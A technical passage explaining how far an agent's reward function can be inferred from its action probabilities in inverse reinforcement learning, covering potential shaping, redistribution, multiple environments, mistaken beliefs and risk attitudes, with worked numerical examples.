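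Rajcic and Søgaard also consider a maze without any cheese. MEG is zero for every policy there, as MacDermott and colleagues intended, because no action can affect whether the mouse gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour in the maze is equally goal-directed. They conclude that goal-directedness depends on how the analyst models an agent and is not an objective property of the agent. This is a serious objection to using MEG to measure how goal-directed an agent is, but it matters less for choosing between two stated reward functions, because a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse likes cheese. Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is harder to deal with, because each mouse's best action depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

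### Fitting a reward with weights

To fit a reward function with explicit weights, an analyst first chooses a family of reward functions with adjustable numbers θ. For each candidate, the analyst computes the soft action values Q_θ from the transition probabilities and compares their differences with those implied by the policy. The best candidate minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s w(s) \sum_{a} \left[\lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b_s \mid s)} - \bigl(Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,b_s)\bigr)\right]^2$$

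where w(s) is the weight of state s and b_s is a reference action, such as the one the agent takes most often there. If some candidate matches every log-odds exactly, it makes L zero whatever the weights are. Any set of positive weights then leads to the same answer, or to the same group of equally good answers.

A weight of zero is different because it discards the information from that state. Suppose the analyst weights the three fruit choices by their divergence from an even split. The agent splits evenly between an apple and a pear, so that choice gets no weight, and the value of a pear could be anything. If the analyst then picks the smallest reward function that fits, as Belomestny and colleagues do, it will assign pears a value of zero. The analyst will then predict that the agent takes a pear over nothing half the time, when the correct figure is 80 percent.

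Positive weights can also mislead when no candidate fits. Suppose the analyst assumes that every apple adds the same amount to an outcome's value, but one apple is worth 1.39 to the agent and two are worth 4.60. No single amount per apple fits both values, and the best compromise depends on the weights.

| Weight | Value per apple | Predicted probability of taking one apple (actual 0.80) | Predicted probability of taking two apples (actual 0.99) |
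|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.986 |
| Precision, p(1 − p) | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.958 |
| Divergence from an even split | 2.23 | 0.90 | 0.989 |

With precision weights, the analyst predicts that the agent will turn down two apples about 4 percent of the time, four times as often as it actually does. Precision weights would therefore be a bad choice for someone who wants to know how reliably the agent avoids a serious mistake. Weighting by divergence gets that figure almost right but overstates how much the agent wants a single apple. It would also give wrong results if the agent's choices were noisier in some states than in others, since a noisy choice can look unimportant.

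With exact probabilities, the analyst can check for this kind of error by refitting the reward with different weights. Here the value per apple moves from 1.57 to 2.23, which sampling error cannot explain, so some assumption in the model must be wrong. The errors in individual states help to locate it. Every fit overestimates the value of one apple and underestimates the value of two, which suggests letting the second apple be worth more than the first.

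## Do exact action probabilities in one environment determine the reward?

Exact action probabilities in one environment do not determine the reward. Even if an observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature exactly, infinitely many reward functions would produce the same policy. An action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to, and the action probabilities depend only on the total.

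### One reward function for every choice of state values

Since Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state, the earlier identity λ log π(a | s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr]$$

where s′ is the next state. An observer who knew V could calculate every reward from this. But the policy says nothing about V, and Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that any other function would do as well. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

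$$r_v(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(s')\bigr]$$

is a reward function for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the soft value. No other reward function has both properties.

To see why, suppose the soft values of the next states are given by v. The value of action a is then r_v(s,a) + γE[v(s′)], which equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The term v(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels in the softmax formula and leaves π. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the soft value of the state is v(s), which is consistent with the values we assumed.

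The proof also has to show that the soft value V* equals v. Cao and colleagues consider the state where the gap V* − v is smallest. They show that this gap is at least γ times a weighted average of the gaps at the next states, and that average can't be below the smallest gap. The smallest gap is therefore at least γ times itself, so it can't be negative when γ is less than 1. A similar argument shows that the largest gap can't be positive, so V* and v are equal.

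Counting unknowns also shows that the action probabilities don't determine the reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns free, one for the value of each state. In a maze of 100 squares with four moves in each, the observer has to work out 400 rewards from 300 numbers.

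Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it for discrete choice models in 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also differ in situations that have zero probability of arising.

Every policy that gives each action a positive probability is therefore soft-optimal for some reward function. The easiest such reward to find is λ log π(a | s), Kallus's stand-in reward, which comes from setting v to zero everywhere. An agent with this reward gains nothing by looking ahead, since every state has a value of zero. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent, because they treat an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward.

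An epsilon-greedy program is soft-optimal in this sense, and so is a table of randomly chosen action probabilities. An observer who assumes soft optimality therefore learns nothing about whether that assumption is true by finding a reward function that fits perfectly. To test the assumption, the observer has to restrict which reward functions are allowed or see the agent in more than one environment.

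### Potential shaping

If two of these reward functions have state values v and v + u, they differ by u(s) − γE[u(s′)]. This is a case of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. Engineers use shaping to speed up training. In a maze, for instance, Φ might be higher for squares closer to the exit, so the program gets some reward for progress long before it first escapes.

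Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the added rewards cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes its total reward by the same amount whatever it does. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from shaping and multiplying every reward by a positive number, any change to the reward could alter the optimal policy in some environment.

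In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how far each kind of policy determines the reward in a single known environment. Soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies both determine it up to shaping, with a further ambiguity if the reward may depend on the next state. The formula for r_v also works for a Boltzmann-rational agent if we replace log π(a | s) with the log of the ratio of π(a | s) to the probability of the most likely action in that state. An optimal policy determines the reward much less precisely, because it is compatible with any reward function that has the same best actions.

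### Two explanations of one preference

Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to room A or right to room B. It then stays in that room forever and collects that room's reward at each step. The discount factor is 0.9, the temperature is 1, and the agent goes left with probability 0.8, so the log-odds of going left are log 4, or about 1.39.

A room that pays x per step is worth x(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10x on arrival, which is 9x from the junction. So the policy tells the observer that

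$$1.39 = (r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) + 9\,(r_A - r_B)$$

and nothing more. Perhaps the agent gets 1.39 more for turning left than for turning right, and the rooms pay the same. Or perhaps the turns pay the same, and room A pays 0.154 more per step than room B. The agent could even dislike turning left, at a cost of 3, and put up with it because room A pays 0.487 more per step.

In terms of Theorem 1, the agent that wants the turn has v(A) = v(B) = 0, and the agent that wants the room has v(A) = 1.54 and v(B) = 0. There are four rewards and one independent probability, so three numbers are free, one for each state.

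Both explanations fit the agent's current behaviour perfectly, but their predictions differ if its circumstances change. The table gives the probability of going left.

| Change | Agent wants the turn | Agent wants room A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temperature falls to 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Discount factor falls to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Left leads to A half the time and otherwise to B | 0.80 | 0.67 |
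| The exits swap destinations | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, an extra reward of 0.154 per step in room A is worth only 0.154 from the junction, because later rewards are discounted so heavily. If going left reaches room A only half the time, its advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.69, and the odds become two to one.

A reward function that fits the old environment can therefore fail badly in a new one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *entangled* if it has the original environment built into it in this way. Their main example is log π. In the maze, log π gives −0.22 for turning left and −1.61 for turning right, regardless of which room each turn leads to. If someone swapped the exits, a new program trained on this reward would still go left 80 percent of the time, even if the original agent only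 ever wanted room A. In several of their experiments, a learner trained on such a reward just copied the expert's old actions after the environment had changed.

Researchers who need a single answer often pick one by convention. Kang describes one convention from econometrics and another from machine learning. A common choice in economics is to set the reward of one action in each state to zero. Each room in the example has only one action, so this convention sets the rewards in both rooms to zero and attributes everything to the turn. Another option is to prefer a simple reward, such as one that is zero almost everywhere, as in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A reward chosen by any of these conventions will reproduce the policy, but its predictions for the swapped exits are only as reliable as the assumption behind the convention.

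### A second discount factor or environment

The table also suggests how to separate the explanations. Suppose the observer finds another agent with the same reward function and temperature but a discount factor of 0.5, and it goes left with probability 0.7. Its log-odds are 0.85, and a difference in pay between the rooms now counts once instead of nine times:

$$0.85 = (r_{\text{left}} - r_{\text{right}}) + (r_A - r_B)$$

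Subtracting this from the earlier equation shows that room A gives 0.067 more reward per step than room B. Turning left must then give 0.78 more reward than turning right, so the agents prefer both turning left and being in room A.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each agent's policy is compatible with a family of reward functions, one for every choice of state values, and the shared reward must belong to both families. With n states and k actions, setting the two formulas for the reward equal gives nk linear equations in 2n unknown state values. If these equations determine one agent's state values up to an added constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments or discount factors with this property *value-distinguishing*.

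The definition is hard to check directly, so *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Paul Rolland and colleagues, replaces it with an equivalent test. A matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1, which is one less than the number of unknowns because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

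When only the discount factor differs, the test fails if we can assign numbers to the states, not all equal, so that in every state the agent's choice of action has no effect on the expected number at the next step.

The junction fails this test. The agent cannot influence a function that is 1 at the junction and 0 in both rooms, because it leaves the junction after one step whatever it does. Two discount factors therefore determine how the turns compare and how the rooms compare, but not whether a step at the junction is better than a step in a room. If the agent could also wait at the junction, that comparison would affect its choices and the junction would pass.

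An observer can't infer some rewards, no matter how many agents they study. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous variable*, a part of the state that changes on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. An agent may enjoy sunshine, but if it can't affect the weather, that enjoyment never influences its actions.

All 100 randomly generated environments, each with 18 states and five actions, passed the rank test. In a grid of 100 squares, comparing two agents whose moves went astray with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 recovered the reward up to a constant. Comparing agents that differed only in their discount factor also recovered the reward.

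When Rolland and colleagues added a wind that blew the agent off course, the wind direction was exogenous and the reward was no longer identifiable. But after observing four agents under different wind conditions, they could predict the best policy under new ones, because predicting behaviour in a new environment requires less information than finding the reward. They prove that such prediction is possible exactly when watching an agent in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward. At the junction, for example, observing the agent at two discount factors is enough to predict its choices at any third, even though one comparison between rewards remains unknown.

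They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The firm's action probabilities in two versions of the model, with different amounts of fluctuation, did not determine its reward, but they determined how it would invest when the productivity shocks were fifteen times as large as in the more volatile version. The reward could be identified exactly once it was assumed to be a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment.

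In practice, the two situations must differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be solvable but very sensitive to error. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two log-odds shifts the estimated difference in reward between the rooms by about 0.01. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error shifts it by 0.11, which is most of the 0.154 that the observer is trying to detect.

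The agent also has to adapt to the change. Suppose the agent is a trained program that cannot see where the exits lead, and an engineer swaps them. The program will keep going left with probability 0.8, just like an agent that wants to turn left for its own sake, although it may have learned to go left to reach room A. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one agent in an environment that changes over time, but they too assume that the agent adjusts its policy to each change.

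Observing an optimal agent, even in a well-chosen series of environments, can't reveal the size of the rewards, because doubling them all leaves every choice the same. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with Amin and Singh's, in which a series of suitable environments determines, up to an added constant and a scale factor, a reward that depends only on the state.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

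If the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the agent's current state, one environment can be enough. Both turns start from the junction, so they must give the same immediate reward. The preference for left must then come from the rewards in the rooms, and room A must give 0.154 more reward per step.

Fu and colleagues based adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) on this assumption. AIRL trains a classifier to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, while the learner is trained to fool it. The classifier's score for a move from s to s′ is the sum of a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s). The shaping term can account for the value of future states, which leaves g to represent the immediate reward. Fu and colleagues prove that in suitable deterministic environments, if the true reward depends only on the state, g matches it up to a constant and h matches the value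 function. They also recovered the true reward in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave any reward.

The proof requires the environment to satisfy a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Cao and colleagues object that the condition doesn't state precisely what the agent's actions must be able to do. An agent with only one action reveals nothing about the reward through its behaviour, yet its environment can still satisfy the condition on some readings. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases where the condition holds but AIRL fails to recover the reward.

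In the corrected version by Cao and colleagues, two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. In a deterministic environment, the observer can identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states. The same holds when outcomes are random, provided the agent has enough different actions in each state. Rooms A and B are linked because the agent can reach either from the junction. Nothing leads back to the junction, so its reward remains unknown. Two discount factors left the same gap, and Rolland and colleagues show that the two conditions are equivalent.

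Unlike soft optimality alone, the assumption of a state-only reward can conflict with a policy. Suppose there were a second junction with the same two exits, left to room A and right to room B. A state-only reward would require the agent to go left equally often at both. If it went left 80 percent of the time at one and 60 percent at the other, no such reward would fit. In general, Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists if and only if some function v satisfies

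$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a] - \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,b]\bigr)$$

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b.

A policy can pass this test even if the assumption is false. With a single junction, a solution exists whatever the probabilities are. If the agent actually liked turning left, the observer would wrongly conclude that it preferred room A. The observer would then predict that the agent would go left 20 percent of the time after the exits were swapped, but it would still go left 80 percent of the time.

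### Deterministic environments and deadlines

The junction is deterministic, so removing randomness from the environment isn't enough to determine the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows how much it helps for soft-optimal agents that always start in the same state and act for a fixed number of steps. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward divided by the temperature. The observer can therefore calculate the difference in total reward between any two trajectories, but not how each total is divided among the steps.

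A deadline can reveal that too, if the reward for each action stays the same over time. The log-odds of the agent's last choice depend only on immediate rewards, because nothing comes afterwards. Suppose the agent can wait at the junction and is still there with one move left. If it wants the turn, it will still go left four times as often as right. If it wants room A, it will take the two exits equally often, because it has no time left to benefit from being there. Once the observer knows how the immediate rewards compare within each state, the agent's earlier choices show how states compare with each other.

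Kim and colleagues show when exact action probabilities determine the reward in deterministic environments where the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere else. The deadline must be far enough away, and no whole number greater than 1 may divide the length of every round trip. A game piece that alternates between black and white squares violates the second condition, because every round trip takes an even number of steps. Adding 1 to the reward on every black square and subtracting 1/γ on every white one would not affect its behaviour, because the changes cancel in pairs and any amount left over is the same for every route from the same square.

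The problem would go away if the piece could stay in place for a step. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse likes from its path through a maze of cheeses, scents and traps should make sure the mouse can stay in place.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with random outcomes, provided that the agent has enough different actions and the observer knows any reward given at the end. But if the reward may change from one step to the next, the full ambiguity returns, with an arbitrary number for every state at every step. The method also requires an agent that takes the deadline into account, because the observer has nothing to compare if the action probabilities are the same at every step.

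### What one policy does determine

Even without a second environment or any restriction on the reward, a soft-optimal policy with a known temperature determines some reward differences exactly. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, future value cancels, and the difference in their immediate rewards equals the temperature times their log-odds. For example, at a temperature of 1, an agent that enters a room through the red door four times as often as through the blue one must get 1.39 more reward for using the red door. This difference in reward stays the same if someone later changes where the doors lead.

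The same cancellation works for longer routes. In a deterministic environment, shaping adds the same amount to any two routes of equal length with the same start and end. If the routes round the north and south shores of a lake are equally long, the observer can therefore tell how much better the north route is for the agent than the south, without knowing how much the agent wants to reach the other side.

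Kallus's stand-in reward compares policies correctly within one environment, so an observer can use it to work out what the agent would do if it stopped choosing at random. This is why both columns of the table agree when the temperature falls. The observer can also predict what the agent would do if someone closed a passage, because shaping still cancels as long as the remaining passages lead where they did before.

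If a passage is rerouted, however, predicting what the agent will do requires knowing how much it values the places themselves. We cannot tell from one policy even whether the agent would rather be in room A or room B.

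## What changes when outcomes are random?

When an action can lead to several outcomes, the probability that the agent takes it depends on the average value the agent places on those outcomes. To infer how much the agent values each outcome, an observer also needs to know how likely the outcome is, how likely the agent thinks it is, and how the agent feels about risk. Even then, several sets of values usually fit the action probabilities.

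### Averages hide the outcomes

Suppose a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1 can either take a certain reward of 1 or pull a lever that sends it to a red or blue room with equal probability. The agent gets a reward on arrival, and the run ends. If the agent pulls the lever half the time, the lever's expected reward must be 1. The rewards might be 2 in the red room and 0 in the blue, or 1 in each.

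Now suppose somebody adjusts the lever so that it leads to the red room 90 percent of the time. Pulling it is worth 1.8 if the rewards are 2 and 0, but still 1.0 if they are both 1. The agent will pull it 69 percent of the time in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

Skalse and colleagues call this ambiguity *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution if they have the same average for every state and action:

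$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_1(s,a,S')\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_2(s,a,S')\bigr]$$

Redistribution doesn't change any action value, so we can't detect it from anything calculated from them. Redistribution and potential shaping are the only ambiguities that remain when we infer a reward function from a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy.

In a deterministic environment, each action has one possible next state, so redistribution can only change the rewards for transitions that never happen, but it can change those by any amount. If one of these transitions later becomes possible, the old policy provides no information about its reward.

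Like potential shaping, redistribution is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, but it can be very harmful if the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any new transition probabilities, and any choice of average rewards where the probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old policy perfectly and gives those averages. In the lever example, the two arrival rewards only have to add up to 2. Rewards of 12.25 and −10.25 make the adjusted lever worth 10, while rewards of −12.75 and 14.75 make it worth −10.

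Skalse and Abate extend this result by measuring how differently two reward functions rank the possible policies. They find that if the transition probabilities change for even one action in one state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the old policy come arbitrarily close to ranking all policies in opposite orders. They prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor, where the ambiguity comes from potential shaping.

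These theorems hold however small the change is, but a small change alters the lever's value by a large amount only if the rewards are enormous. If the lever's chance of leading to the red room rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, the lever is worth 10 only if the rewards are 451 and −449. An observer who knew that both rewards were between 0 and 2 could be sure that the adjusted lever was worth between 0.98 and 1.02. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case, and note that an observer may do better if the true reward is likely to be simple and the inference method favours simple rewards.

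Cao and colleagues assume that the reward can depend only on the current state and action. This makes redistribution impossible, but the same ambiguity then appears one step later. In the original maze, going straight on led with equal probability to a room with a reward of 20 or to an empty room. A reward of 10 in each room would produce the same policy at the junction. This is potential shaping, with potentials of 10 in one room and −10 in the other, which average to zero.

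If the agent adapts to the adjusted lever, its new action probabilities give a second equation, which is enough to determine both arrival rewards. Another option is to ask the agent to compare outcomes instead of actions. At a temperature of 1, someone with arrival rewards of 2 and 0 should prefer a run that ended in the red room to one that ended in the blue room 88 percent of the time, while someone with equal rewards should choose each half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons, between every possible pair of trajectories or parts of trajectories, determine the reward for every transition that can happen. Their result depends on the noise in the comparisons having the assumed form. Perfectly consistent comparisons would reveal only the order of the outcomes, which is not enough to predict how someone will choose between gambles.

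### Luck mistaken for choice

Some inverse reinforcement learning methods treat the probability of a whole trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its total reward divided by the temperature. This is correct for soft-optimal agents in deterministic environments. Gleave and Toyer explain that extending the formula to random environments by multiplying it by the transition probabilities makes the agent appear to seek risk.

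Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or an even gamble on 3 or −3, and the temperature is 1. The trajectory-level model gives the three possible trajectories these weights:

| Trajectory | Weight | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain reward | exp(1) = 2.72 | 0.213 |
| Gamble and win 3 | ½ × exp(3) = 10.04 | 0.785 |
| Gamble and lose 3 | ½ × exp(−3) = 0.02 | 0.002 |

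The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble with probability 0.79 and win about 400 times as often as it loses, although the gamble is even. No policy could achieve this, because an agent that always gambled would still win only half the time.

A soft-optimal agent averages over the two outcomes before choosing. The gamble is worth 0 to it and the certain reward is worth 1, so it gambles with probability 0.27. If the possible loss were 300 instead of 3, it would almost never gamble. The trajectory-level model would still predict 0.79, because the weight of the losing trajectory is almost zero either way.

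The two models differ in how they value the next state. Leaving out discounting, they calculate the value of an action as

$$\text{trajectory-level: } r(s,a) + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{V(s')/\lambda}\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{soft-optimal: } r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\bigr]$$

The trajectory-level formula combines the values of possible next states much as a soft-optimal agent combines the values of actions, so it gives good outcomes more weight than their probabilities. For the same next-state values, its result is never lower than the soft-optimal formula's, and the two are equal when the outcome is certain. Here it gives the gamble a value of 2.31.

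Brian Ziebart, who had proposed the trajectory-level model with colleagues in 2008, later introduced a correction based on *causal entropy*. The entropy of a trajectory is the entropy from the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them, plus the entropy from the environment's random transitions. Causal entropy includes only the agent's choices. Maximising reward plus causal entropy gives the soft-optimal policy.

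If the agent also received a bonus for the environment's randomness, it would have a reason to seek out actions with unpredictable outcomes. In the example, the gamble adds log 2, or 0.69, to the entropy of the trajectory, so an agent that maximised reward plus the entropy of the whole trajectory would gamble with probability 0.42. This is well above 0.27, but lower than 0.79 because the agent cannot change its chance of winning.

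Using the wrong model can badly distort the inferred reward. Suppose an observer sees the soft-optimal agent gamble 27 percent of the time. The observer knows that the certain reward is worth 1 and that the gamble's outcomes are worth x and −x, but doesn't know x. Under the trajectory-level model, only x = 0 fits, so the observer would conclude that the agent doesn't care whether it wins or loses, although the true value is 3.

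Trajectory-level methods remain popular because they don't require a model of the environment, which is hard to obtain for something like a walking robot. Gleave and Toyer point out that one of them, Guided Cost Learning, has a sound justification only when transitions are deterministic.

### Mistaken transition probabilities

So far, the observer and the agent have both known the true transition probabilities. Suppose a soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1 can either take a guaranteed reward of 1 or press a button that gives it a prize half the time and nothing otherwise. The prize is worth 4 to the agent, so pressing the button is worth 2 on average, and the agent presses it 73 percent of the time.

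An observer can tell from the agent's action probabilities that pressing the button is worth 2 on average. But an observer who thinks the button delivers the prize only a quarter of the time will infer that the prize is worth 8, and one who thinks it does so 90 percent of the time will infer 2.2. The inferred value is off by a factor of the true probability divided by the assumed one, so small errors in the probability matter most for rare outcomes. Suppose the agent can choose between two paths that are identical except that one has a 1 percent chance of a fall. If the agent takes the risky path 12 percent of the time, a fall must have a value of about −200 to it. An observer who puts the chance of a fall at 0.1 percent will infer a value of −2,000, although the two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point.

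If rewards can depend on the next state, the error has no upper limit. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard behavioural models is robust to any mistake about the transition probabilities. However small the mistake, an observer may infer a reward function that fits the policy perfectly but whose best policies differ from those of the true reward. As with the lever, a small mistake can cause a large error only if the inferred rewards are very large.

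The agent may also be mistaken about how often the button works. If it thinks the button works a quarter of the time, pressing is worth only 1 to it, and it will press half the time. An observer who uses the true probability will infer that the prize is worth 2 instead of 4. If the agent then learns the true probability, it will start pressing 73 percent of the time, while the observer will still expect 50 percent. A program can produce the same error without having beliefs in any richer sense. If it learned its policy in a simulator where the button worked a quarter of the time, and it cannot adapt to a button that works half the time, the observer should use the probabilities from training.

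Several researchers have tried to infer beliefs and rewards together. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) starts from the idea that a person's seemingly poor actions may be nearly optimal under their own beliefs about how actions affect the environment. Its method estimates those beliefs, then uses them to infer what the person is trying to do. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, estimating beliefs made models of people's intentions more accurate. One use is *shared autonomy*, in which a program helps a person control a machine. With an estimate of how the person expects the machine to respond, the program can infer where they are trying to go, even if their commands would take the machine somewhere else.

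*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies a similar idea to foraging, where an animal can't see which places have food. The method assumes the agent acts rationally on its own model of the task, and searches for the model that makes its behaviour most likely. In the experiments, the estimated parameters closely matched the agent's actual ones. The method can also test for particular false beliefs, such as the belief that two independent food sources are linked. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to continuous states and actions. It trains a set of optimal agents covering many possible rewards and beliefs, then finds the combination that best explains the observed behaviour. It recovered the correct combination for a simulated agent, but real animals may not meet the method's assumptions as that agent did.

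A single choice isn't enough to separate an agent's beliefs from its rewards. An agent that chooses between a certain reward of 1 and pressing a button for a possible prize, and presses half the time, might think it has a 25 percent chance of a prize worth 4, or a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 10. Offering it a choice between the prize for certain and the reward of 1 would show which. If it took the prize 95 percent of the time, the prize would have to be worth 4, and the agent must think the button works a quarter of the time. Inferring beliefs and rewards together depends on having choices like these, which vary either the prize or its chance while keeping the other fixed.

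### Risk attitude or the value of outcomes?

All three standard behavioural models assume that agents care only about average reward, but people often accept a lower average reward to avoid risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) represents attitudes to risk with a *utility function* U, which rises with the total reward. The agent maximises the average of U(total reward) instead of the average total reward. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U flattens out as the total grows, and risk-seeking if U gets steeper.

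Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose 4 coins for certain or a gamble with an even chance of 16 coins or nothing. The gamble pays 8 coins on average, so the agent may be risk-averse. For example, each coin might give a reward of 1 and U might be the square root of the total reward, so that both options have an average utility of 2. But the agent could also be risk-neutral and value large prizes less per coin. If 4 coins give a reward of 2 and 16 coins give a reward of 4, both options have an average reward of 2.

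The explanations make different predictions for other choices. The table gives the probability of taking the first option, calculated with the softmax formula at a temperature of 1.

| Choice | Large prizes worth less per coin | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 coins, or an even chance of 16 or nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two prizes of 4 coins, or one prize of 16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 coins, or an even chance of 16 or nothing, when the agent already has 100 coins | 0.50 | 0.45 |

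The second choice involves no risk, so an observer can use it to separate the value of the prizes from the agent's attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in a deterministic environment, the utility function does not affect which policies are optimal, because a higher total reward always has a higher utility. An observer can therefore use choices with certain outcomes to learn how the agent ranks total rewards, and then use gambles to learn about its attitude to risk.

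The third choice depends on what the agent has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to behave this way. Someone with nothing may prefer a certain 50 euros to a gamble on 150 euros or nothing, but take the gamble if they already have 1,000 euros. A policy that depends only on the present situation can represent this behaviour only if the situation includes the running total. An observer who can read a policy should therefore check whether the action probabilities at the same place change with the amount collected so far.

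Even when the observer knows the reward function and the complete policy, many utility functions may fit. Lazzati and Metelli prove that some of them can give wrong predictions if the transition probabilities or the rewards change, and that observing the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity. Their agents are optimal, so each choice provides only an inequality. If an agent takes 4 coins over an even chance of 16, the utility of 4 coins must be at least half that of 16, with the utility of nothing set to zero. Exact action probabilities would be more informative if they followed a softmax of average utility with a known temperature. Each gamble would then give an equation, and the observer could recover the whole utility function by varying the odds and the prizes.

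Inferring the rewards and the attitude to risk together is harder. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) represents risk aversion by an average that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. To make the problem solvable, it assumes the agent's risk aversion is one of a finite list of candidates, and its method identifies which one by asking the agent questions.

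An observer who uses the trajectory-level model in a random environment also assumes that the agent likes risk. The model assigns the gamble on 3 or −3 a value of 2.31, which is the certain reward that an agent with the utility function exp(total reward) would consider equally good. Such an agent likes risk because that function gets steeper as the total grows.

### When uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer

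Uncertainty can also help an observer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies a person who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing the right answer. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. The observer wants to know how the doctor weighs the mistake of treating a healthy patient against the mistake of failing to treat a sick one.

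Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. If a patient's probability of having a heart attack, given the evidence, is q, then treatment has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and doing nothing has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treatment is at least as good when q is at least c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment has c = 0.1, and treats everyone whose risk is 10 percent or more.

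An observer who knows each patient's risk can therefore find c by looking for the risk at which the doctor starts to treat. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate will be within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of observed decisions is at least

$$\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

Here p_c measures how common it is for a patient's risk to be close to c. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor.

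If the evidence always makes the right answer obvious, p_c is zero and the observer can't learn c. Every competent doctor would treat the patients who were having heart attacks and send the others home, however bad they thought it was to miss a heart attack or treat someone who wasn't having one. Similarly, if a government doesn't quarantine a traveller cleared by a perfectly accurate test, we learn nothing about how it weighs public health against freedom of movement.

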